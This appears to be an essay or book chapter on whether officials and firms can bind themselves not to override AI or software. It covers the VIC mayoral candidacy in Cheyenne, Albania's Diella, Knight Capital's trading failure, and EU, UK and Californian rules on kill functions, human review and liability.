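An elected politician who promises to obey an AI still has the power to override it, because the law gives the powers of an office to a person. The politician can't give up that power the way Tornado Cash's developers could, by destroying their keys. In 2024 a candidate for mayor in Wyoming promised to carry out every decision made by a chatbot called VIC. In 2025 Albania's prime minister made a vaguer commitment when he presented Diella, an AI "minister" that he said would make public contracts free of corruption. Both systems use large language models, so they are AI, unlike the programs in the Quoine and blockchain cases.

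### Miller's offer to Cheyenne

Victor Miller worked at the public library in Cheyenne, a city of about 65,000 people. He used OpenAI's tools to build a chatbot called VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen. Thier (2024) reports in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* that Miller offered to serve as VIC's "meat avatar". According to StateScoop's *Cheyenne, Wyoming, elects human mayor*, VIC would make "100% of the decisions", and Miller would sign the paperwork and attend the ribbon-cuttings.

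Miller wrote that it was time to move beyond "human bias and self-interest in public office". When Thier asked why he didn't run himself, Miller answered that he was as much a part of the problem as anyone.

Voters had little idea what VIC would do. Miller described its politics as pragmatic and perhaps slightly left of centre, "kind of what you'd expect" from a mainstream OpenAI model. A voter could have asked VIC in July whether to raise water charges, but it might have answered differently in January after processing the city's accounts. Human candidates change their minds too, but most have a record that voters can examine.

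Miller said he was the first person to put AI directly on the ballot. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril calls this false and points to Andrew Gray, who stood for the British Parliament in 2023 as an "AI-powered" candidate and won 99 votes. Gray promised to use Polis, a program that collects and sorts people's opinions. Miller went further by promising to let the AI make the decisions.

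### Whose name could be on the ballot

Miller first filed to run under VIC's name. After receiving a complaint, Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, wrote to the city clerk, who certifies candidates. Gray argued that a candidate must be a qualified elector, which "necessitates being a real person". The city replaced VIC's name with Miller's.

The county clerk, Debra Lee, later explained that VIC could not run because it was not a registered voter, and that listing it would confuse people. She also noted that Miller had consistently distinguished between himself and the program.

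Miller stayed on the ballot, and the officials did not stop him from promising voters that he would obey VIC. But if he had won, he would have had the mayor's legal duties. If VIC had recommended an unlawful contract and Miller had signed it, a court could easily have identified him as the person responsible for signing it.

Miller came fourth with 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%. The incumbent, Patrick Collins, received 6,286. David Karpf, a professor of media and public affairs, had called the idea of an AI candidate a "gimmick" in CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024). Miller's result is weak evidence of what voters think about AI government, since he was little known and some of his votes may have been protest votes.

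### What could have held Miller to his promise

Miller had made only a public promise, the weakest form of binding. Courts generally do not enforce campaign promises, so a voter could not have made him obey VIC. Breaking the promise would have put his reputation at greater risk than most politicians' because he had offered voters almost nothing else.

As with the charity's ranking, voters could have noticed a breach only if Miller had published his conversations with VIC. Even that might not have been enough, because whoever writes the questions can strongly influence the answers. Suppose a mayor wants to close a swimming pool without breaking his promise to follow a chatbot. He could ask it how to save $400,000 a year, give it a report on the pool's losses and leave out the survey showing how many children use it. He could also ask the same question ten times, since a chatbot's answers vary,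 and publish only the answer he liked.

A stricter arrangement would have let the city council write the questions and choose the documents, and required the mayor to accept the first answer. Miller could also have promised to forfeit a large sum if he didn't follow that answer, as Schelling's house buyer did. A law requiring the mayor to obey VIC would have been even stronger, but it might have met the same objection as VIC's candidacy, that only a real person can hold the office.

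Keeping the promise could also have meant breaking the law, if VIC had recommended something illegal. An exception for unlawful or dangerous recommendations would have solved this, but then VIC would not have made all the decisions.

The promise would have made Miller harder to hold accountable in Bovens's sense. The council and the voters could have questioned him, and the voters could have removed him at the next election. But like the charity's director, he could have explained only why he followed VIC. He could have read out VIC's reasons, but a chatbot's explanation may not describe how it produced its answer.

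Supporters might argue that a city agrees to this by electing such a mayor, and elections do bind people who voted for somebody else. But residents can normally still try to change an official's mind between elections. A mayor who really obeyed VIC would resist lobbyists offering favours, but would also be unable to act when a resident noticed a mistake, unless somebody passed the resident's objection on to VIC.

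### OpenAI's power to switch VIC off

In June 2024 OpenAI cut off access to VIC, saying that Miller had broken its rules against using its tools for political campaigning. CNN reported that the company had shut down tools for two AI candidates. Miller had told Wired that he would move to Llama 3, Meta's downloadable model. Instead he built "VIC 2.0" on OpenAI's service, and Thier reports that it worked identically.

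OpenAI, which nobody in Cheyenne had elected, could therefore override the AI that Miller had promised to follow. Its stated objection was to campaigning, so it might have let a sitting mayor use the service, but the city would have depended on its continued permission. If OpenAI had withdrawn that permission on the day a budget was due, Miller would have had to decide on the budget himself or leave it undecided.

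A supplier can also change a city's decisions without meaning to. Companies regularly replace their models, and a new version may weigh police spending against road repairs differently from the old one. A politician who promises to follow "VIC" without naming a version has promised to follow whatever model the supplier provides under that name.

With a downloaded model, Miller would not have depended on OpenAI, but whoever ran the computer would have had more power. That person could have changed VIC's instructions or replaced the model without telling anyone. An independent body could have looked after the model and recorded every change, but residents would then have had to trust that body.

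### Rama's AI minister

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister since 2013, presented Diella on 11 September 2025 with the cabinet for his fourth term. The name comes from the Albanian word for sun. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) had launched Diella that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft helped create it.

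Diella's new job was in public procurement, the buying of goods and services with public money, usually from firms that submit competing bids. Accounts of its role differed from the start. bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) reported that Diella would oversee all procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) said it would independently assess each bid, and anticor.world (2025) said it would choose the winners.

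DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Rama promised tenders would be "100% incorruptible". According to Jakes's *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, he later explained to the New York Times that completely fair dealings are difficult in a country where people are related to one another. Unlike a machine, an official may have to choose between a cousin's firm and a stranger's.

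Rama promised a result but, unlike Miller, did not clearly promise to carry out whatever the AI decided. His promise would make little sense unless officials left Diella's choices alone, but DW found a month later that the government had given no details of how humans would supervise Diella.

### Who answers for Diella

On 12 September President Bajram Begaj signed a decree appointing Rama. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* quotes Article 2 of the decree, which gives the prime minister responsibility for the "establishment and functioning" of the AI ministry. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) placed this in Article 3. But the president's office itself referred to Article 2, in a statement printed in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*

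Begaj later appointed 16 ministers, and Diella was not among them. The Albanian Government's page on the swearing-in mentions Diella only as part of Rama's duties. In a speech to parliament, Rama called Diella the minister of state for artificial intelligence, but then described it as included in the decree "as part of my responsibility".

Diella's ministerial title caused a constitutional dispute. DW reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. Legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens in a way that no algorithm can be. According to CP24 (2025), Begaj stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post when journalists asked whether the arrangement broke the constitution. In Periskopi's *Berisha sends "Dielle" to Constitutional*, opposition leader Sali Berisha said his party would take the decree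 to the Constitutional Court.

The decree weakens this objection because it formally makes a human responsible and gives no office to a machine. The objection would be stronger if Diella began awarding contracts and officials treated its choices as final, because Rama would then be responsible for decisions that no natural person had made.

Other critics worried about blame. A philosopher quoted by Channels TV said that a politician takes responsibility, but people would treat the machine as perfect and be unable to go against its decisions. An Albanian Facebook user quoted in Tirana Times predicted that "the stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella".

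The decree partly answers both critics, since Rama cannot easily deny responsibility for Diella. Prime ministers often answer for decisions they did not make, which is fair because they can demand explanations from officials, change the rules and remove people who behave badly. Rama would need similar powers over Diella, including the power to correct it or switch it off.

But those powers make the promise of neutrality less believable, because bidders have a reason to seek Rama's favour if he can change how Diella assesses bids. Without that power, it would seem unfair to hold him responsible for individual awards, although he would still have chosen the system. Albania could reduce this conflict by letting Rama intervene only in public, with written reasons that an independent auditor could check.

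On 18 September Rama used part of his speaking time in parliament to show a video address by Diella. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. Fortune reports that the government's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber in a vote the opposition boycotted. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Diella had distracted the opposition from the government's programme and legitimacy.

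### What Diella has done in procurement

As of late 2026, there is no public evidence that Diella has chosen the winner of a tender. In October 2025 the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot". *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it in much the same way in February 2026.

Diella helps people apply for public services online. Jakes reports that this replaced a system in which people paid bribes for documents and appointments. The change may have reduced corruption, but any reduction comes from putting routine services online, which does not require letting an AI award contracts.

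In January 2026 Jakes reported that Diella would soon summarise bids to help assess which firm was best qualified. By August the government still had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has since set a target of bringing AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the government's Media and Information Agency in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

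On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new system in which a central body will buy for the ministries. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an account by the government's Media and Information Agency, states that technology will support every stage but that decision-making "will remain human". Rama said his government was ready to start building the electronic system, which would let Diella collect a firm's records from more than 40 public registers so that bidders no longer had to gather them. He added that the government was preparing Diella to help with technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids.

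This is much less than the power to choose winners that some reports described in 2025. Rama may still want more, since the news site 24 Orë had reported six days earlier that he was aiming for procurement entirely through AI. The two statements are compatible if AI does all the preparation and a person makes the award, but that person could override Diella. European rules on automated decisions will also apply once Albania joins the EU, which it hopes to do by 2030.

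Some claims about Diella's success are hard to reconcile with this history. Jakes reports that in December 2025, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Jakes also writes that nobody can measure how much Diella has reduced corruption, which fits the other evidence better.

Rama's figures suggest that procurement could improve without Diella. He said that direct negotiations without competition fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If the figures are right, most of this change happened without an AI choosing winners. They do not show that the remaining tenders were honest, because officials can rig a tender that is formally open to everyone.

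### The investigation into AKSHI

In December 2025 the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, were under house arrest, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The special anti-corruption prosecutors, known as SPAK, suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders.

By August 2026 prosecutors had charged both officials with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. bne IntelliNews, summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported that none of the accused had been indicted and that the investigation was continuing. Diella's development was not among the tenders allegedly affected.

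The case therefore gives no evidence that anyone corrupted Diella. It matters because AKSHI oversees Diella and much of the state's other digital infrastructure. AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority, as Tirana Times notes, so Rama is again ultimately responsible for it.

According to SPAK, the group used threats and violence to make competing firms withdraw their appeals. An impartial AI evaluator might achieve little alone against such methods, because even perfect scoring of bids would not protect a firm whose owner was too frightened to complain.

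Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on law and the Western Balkans at King's College London, told the New York Times that the government had not interfered in the investigation, and that exposing the suspects showed the government accepted that corruption was a problem. This is a fair point about Albania's prosecutors, who are human and have used their own judgement in deciding whom to investigate.

### How influence can move to the people behind the system

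Taking a decision away from officials gives people a reason to influence whoever builds the system, supplies its data or maintains it. Suppose two firms bid to build a road. Firm A asks for €10 million and scores 70 out of 100 for quality. Firm B asks for €12 million and scores 90. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price and others get proportionally fewer, so A gets 100 and B gets about 83.

| Weight on price and quality | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
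|---|---|---|---|
| 70% price, 30% quality | 91 | 85 | A |
| 30% price, 70% quality | 79 | 88 | B |

An AI that applied either set of weights without error would treat the firms identically, but whoever chose the weights could have chosen the winner. An official could also favor a firm by writing a specification that only that firm can meet. Human evaluators have the same problem, and using an AI does not remove it. If Diella helps to write specifications and set price limits as well as evaluate bids, the people who control it could influence all three stages.

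Kayser-Bril describes a danger more specific to AI. Somebody could favour certain bidders without leaving a trace by altering the code or adding misleading examples to the training data. A false entry in one of the 40 registers could also make an honest firm look unqualified. A hidden change to a national system could affect every tender, not just the few that a corrupt evaluator might influence.

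"Without a trace" is probably too strong for a well-run system. Engineers can record every change, keep old versions and run the same bids through each one to see whether the ranking changes. A single system may be easier to monitor than hundreds of officials in separate offices. But someone outside AKSHI needs access to those records. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but has not fully explained how it will oversee tenders.

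Albania depends on outside suppliers, as Miller did. Diella uses Microsoft's Azure OpenAI technology, according to anticor.world, so a change to the underlying model could alter how it evaluates bids. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, says she agreed to let the government use them for the e-Albania chatbot for one year, but not for a minister. Shehu reports that Bisha has asked a court to suspend their use and is seeking €1 million. The government denies her claims. A ruling for Bisha might force the government to change the avatar, but would not affect how the software assesses bids.

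In November Rama announced a second assistant, Gjoni. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*, he hopes that losing firms will check the documents page by page and accept that they lost fairly. Checking the documents would give firms better grounds for trust than a promise that the machine is incorruptible, and it would work just as well if a human made the final decision. A firm that found an error would still need someone independent to hear its appeal, and protection from anyone who wanted the appeal withdrawn.

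## Laws that require a way to stop the machine or forbid blaming it

Nobody stopped Victor Miller from promising to obey a chatbot, but in some fields the law limits what such a promise can do. Financial regulators require trading firms to keep control of their programs. The EU has passed a rule on overriding high-risk AI, but it does not apply yet. European data protection law lets people ask for a human to review certain automated decisions. California no longer allows defendants to argue that an AI caused harm on its own, and Britain has decided in advance which company is responsible for how a self-driving car drives.

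Most of these laws let people rely on a machine. They mainly stop people from giving up the ability to intervene, or from blaming the machine afterwards.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

One of the best-known failures to stop a machine involved ordinary software that no one had promised not to override. Knight Capital was a broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that sends orders to exchanges, began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained why in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

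The router split large orders into small ones. To buy 1,000 shares, for example, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each. Until 2003 Knight used a feature called Power Peg, which counted the shares bought and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight then retired the feature but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg. If anyone switched Power Peg back on, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

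In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When orders for the scheme arrived on 1 August, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg.

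Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. These unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. It also had no procedure for halting the router.

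The technicians therefore tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Everyone at Knight was free to override the router and wanted to, but had no prepared way to do it. Disconnecting the router from the market would have required much less understanding than repairing it. A firm that has promised not to intervene has even less reason to plan and practise a shutdown, so it could easily be in Knight's position if it decided to break its promise.

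### Limits and kill functions for trading programs

Knight had violated the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The rule requires these brokers to have controls that block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit, as well as apparent errors, such as duplicates or orders of an abnormal price or size. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost.

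The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. SEC staff confirmed in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the rule covers computer-generated orders and that the broker must be able to adjust the controls in real time.

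A broker therefore cannot validly promise to pass on every order that a client's AI sends. If the AI orders $50 million of shares and the client's limit is $20 million, the broker has to block the order, even if the client asked for no human interference. The rule does not cover ordinary futures, so it would not have applied to K1's trades for Tyndaris. In June 2026 the SEC proposed amending the rule, but the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the changes as conforming amendments that follow from the planned repeal of other trading rules.

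The American rule relies mainly on automatic limits, while European law also requires a kill function. Article 12 of the EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, which Britain has kept in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, whereas Knight's staff could not quickly work out where their positions were coming from.

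The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision by a firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders at once, but that the firm does not need one physical button for all its systems.

The kill function does not reverse completed trades, so it is compatible with a promise like Quoine's that filled orders are irreversible. It also would not have been enough to save Knight, because a router that is still running can replace cancelled orders with new ones, so the firm needs to be able to stop the program as well. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises that a firm using another company's algorithm should have an "unconditional capacity" to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The firm also remains fully responsible for following the trading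 rules, whoever built the algorithm. The briefing is non-binding guidance on rules that are legally binding.

These rules allow a weaker form of no-override arrangement. A European fund manager could agree with a client not to override an AI's individual trades, but could not let the supplier hold the only kill function. If the contract banned the manager from ever using the kill function, the manager would technically still have one, but a regulator would probably object because a firm cannot manage an emergency with a control it has agreed never to use.

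The same briefing contains a rule against human overrides. ESMA expects firms to set "hard blocks", which limit such things as the price, value and volume of orders. A trader must not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of the limit first. Macfarlanes, a law firm, notes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that firms should consider the risks of signals from neural networks and generative AI when they design these controls.

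European regulators therefore treat overrides that restrain the machine differently from overrides that loosen its limits. People must always be able to make the machine trade less, but they should not be able to push it past a safety limit during the trading day.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act extends the idea of a stop control beyond finance. It applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used to choose staff, assess people's credit and grade students. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

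The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

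The words "safe state" matter because an abrupt stop can cause harm. If an AI controls the pressure in a city's water pipes, cutting the AI's power could leave the pumps running at a dangerous setting. A safe stop might return the pumps to a fixed pressure until an engineer takes over.

Article 14 mainly covers what the provider builds, and does not explicitly ban an organisation from promising never to use these powers. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system with an override button and tells its staff that it will dismiss anyone who presses it. The provider may have complied with Article 14, but the bank would struggle to show that its staff had any authority. The bank would have the same difficulty if it publicly promised never to override the scores.

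The Act goes further for AI systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most damage.

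Many no-override arrangements fall outside Article 14. ESMA notes that trading by AI is not currently on the list of high-risk uses, which is reviewed annually. Public procurement is not on it either. Even in an EU country, Article 14 would therefore not require an override for an AI merely because it chose the winners of government tenders, the role some reports attributed to Diella.

No one has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it shortly beforehand. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies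 that will check compliance.

### The right to ask for a human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. National Law Review summarises its Article 22 as prohibiting fully automated decisions based on personal data if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. There are exceptions, including where the person consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

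Suppose an online lender advertises that an AI makes every decision and no employee can change the result. Article 22 lets the AI make the initial decision if automation really is necessary for the contract, but it also gives an applicant whom the AI refuses the right to ask for a human to review the case. Only the applicant can use this right. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and ability to change the decision, so the lender cannot keep its promise.

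This makes the lender's process less neutral. People the AI wrongly refuses have a reason to ask for a review, but those it wrongly accepts do not. Applicants who know their rights and can argue well will also benefit more than others. The lender can reduce this advantage by telling everyone how to request a review and applying written criteria, but some human discretion will return.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person formally approve whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes how a consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score asked for information about the logic behind the score and for data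 to be erased.

SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

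The court was also worried about a gap in people's protection. If the bank alone had counted as making the decision, only the bank would have had to explain the logic behind it, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain.

Under the ruling, a bank that publicly promises to follow every score gives evidence that it draws strongly on them. The company that produces the scores may then be the one making the decisions, with its own duties to the people it scores. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody has objected. The ruling is less certain about a lender that follows the score in, for example, 70% of cases, because that lender can still argue about how much weight it gives the score.

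Article 22 protects individuals, so neither a construction company that loses a tender nor an organisation that applies to the charity for a grant can rely on it. If the charity instead awarded scholarships to students, its promise to accept the AI's ranking could conflict with their rights. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the prohibition but kept the right to human intervention in significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A director who had promised to sign whatever list the AI produced would struggle to show such involvement.

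### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code still lets them present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

Suppose a California water company lets an AI decide how much irrigation water each farm receives. The company promises that no manager will change the amounts, so that nobody can get more water through friendship or bribery. In July the AI cuts off an almond grower's water for nine days. Trees worth $200,000 die, and the grower sues the company for negligence.

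| The company's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The AI did this on its own, so the company is not responsible | No |
| A disease had already killed the trees | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could reasonably have expected such a long cut-off | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The AI's developer supplied a faulty update | Yes, as evidence of another company's fault |
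| The grower ignored a week of warning messages | Yes, as evidence of the grower's own fault |
| The company had promised not to interfere | Probably, but it may harm the company's case |

If the company proved that disease had already killed the trees, it would owe nothing for them. Suppose instead the jury found the company 50% at fault, the developer 30% and the grower 20%. The grower's share would reduce the award to $160,000. For financial losses like these, California law generally allows a claimant to recover the whole award from one of the parties at fault, so the company might have to pay all $160,000 and then try to recover $60,000 from the developer. If the developer was bankrupt, the company would bear the developer's share as well.

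AB 316 bars the excuse that the AI acted alone. The company would have a different excuse, that it had promised not to override the AI. But the grower's lawyer could use that promise to prove negligence, because a careful water company would have kept some way of restoring water to dying trees. The company's best reply would be that the promise prevented corruption and that it had tested the AI thoroughly before making the promise. Its position would be stronger if the promise had included an exception for emergencies.

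A company might accept that it cannot blame the AI for acting autonomously, but still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did. That argument could restore part of the barred excuse. Courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, not every detail of how it happened. The water company may have had no idea that the AI would cut off this grower in July, but it should have known that a system controlling irrigation might send somebody too little water, and that crops would then die.

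Two trade groups that opposed the bill, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI had behaved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version. The final text largely addresses this concern by expressly preserving the other defences.

AB 316 may change the outcome of few cases. The same analysis found no example of a defendant who had used the barred defence successfully, and the law firm Baker Botts thought courts were already likely to reject it. The firm also notes that the law does not create strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it was not careless. The law mainly saves claimants the time and money of fighting the barred defence, whichever company in the supply chain they sue.

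The law also covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, so a smart contract that follows fixed instructions would probably not count as AI. A DAO could therefore argue in California that its code had acted alone, although Lido DAO failed with the similar argument that it was only software.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

The committee's main example of someone trying the barred defence came from Canada. In 2022 Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights for his grandmother's funeral. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. When he applied, Air Canada refused because its policy required people to apply before they flew. The airline said he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

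Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected that argument and held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The airline had to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

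Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision did not depend on whether the chatbot was AI. The reasoning applies at least as well to a modern language model, because a company that puts one on its website has also chosen to let a machine speak to customers for it. But the decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

Air Canada had not promised to honour its chatbot's answers. It tried to override one after Moffatt had relied on it, as Quoine had tried to reverse trades after others had relied on them. A company can therefore owe money because of a machine's statement even if it never agreed not to override the machine. It can avoid much of this risk by checking the answers before customers see them, or by limiting the subjects the chatbot can answer questions about.

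### Moving liability to a named company

AB 316 leaves a court to decide who was at fault, but legislators can also assign responsibility in advance. In the US, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Britain has already passed a law of this kind for self-driving cars.

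Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road in case they need to step in. This is close to an officially approved no-override arrangement. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, may look away from the road and is generally not guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They are still responsible for other matters, such as insurance and children's seat belts.

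A company called the authorised self-driving entity must make sure the car continues to meet the required standard. It must have a good reputation and enough money to carry out its duties. If the car breaks traffic laws, the government can fine the company, order it to correct the problem, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. It is also a crime for the company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they need, and the penalties are heavier if this leads to a death or serious injury.

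Under this arrangement, a car approaching conditions it cannot handle can issue a transition demand, which gives the user a set time to take over. When that time runs out, the user loses the immunity for what happens next, whether or not they have taken the wheel. Users therefore have to stay awake and fit to drive, but do not have to watch the road.

Under the Act, a company whose self-driving car kills a pedestrian may face a large fine and lose its authorisation, but it will not be guilty of causing death by dangerous driving, as a human driver could be, merely because its software drove dangerously. Victims can still get compensation under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the car's insurer pay people whom the car injures. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This closes much of the liability gap but may not satisfy a family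 that wants someone to blame.

The government said in June 2025 that it aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Act's rules give users a reason not to override the car. Suppose a passenger in the driving seat thinks the car is about to hit a cyclist. They are immune from prosecution for the way the car drives if they do nothing, but if they grab the wheel, avoid the cyclist and hit a bus, they may be held responsible for their own driving. A court would probably make allowances for an emergency, and most people would try to save the cyclist anyway. But a person who was less sure of the danger might reasonably choose not to intervene.

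## What happens when people may overrule an algorithm

European rules on override buttons and human review assume that people will catch some of a machine's mistakes without adding too many of their own. Economists have tested this by comparing the decisions people make with an algorithm's advice to those the algorithm would have made alone. The results vary widely. Child-protection workers in one American county seem to have done at least as well as their algorithm would have, while most bail judges in one American city did worse than theirs.

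In most of these studies the algorithm gave a score or a recommendation and a person made the decision, so overruling it meant ignoring its advice. Most of the algorithms were simple formulas, far less capable than the AI models of 2026.

### Experiments on child protection and taxes

American child-protection agencies receive about four million reports of possible abuse or neglect a year and cannot visit every family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning and choose about 30% of the reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the researchers let the teams see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. A formula calculated the score from past welfare records to predict whether the authorities would take the child into foster care within two years. The teams did not have to look at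 the score or follow it.

The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose cases came with a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others. Teams with the score chose different children to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than those whom teams without the score decided not to investigate.

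The formula used only the family's history, but the workers also had the new report. According to meeting notes, teams with the score talked more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together old records, so they could concentrate on what had changed.

The law did not allow a trial in which the formula decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had selected the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation. Even under assumptions that favoured the formula, the workers who had the score did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. The formula alone would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without the score did, with no sign that this would have protected those children better.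 The trial is therefore strong evidence that the score helped the workers, but weaker evidence that the workers improved on the score.

Two experiments in Senegal, on different tax decisions, reached opposite results. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, varied how much officials or algorithms determined the taxable value of properties in the capital, and compared the results with valuations by real estate assessors. The algorithms were significantly more accurate. They also made the tax fairer between owners of similar properties and between owners of cheap and expensive ones.

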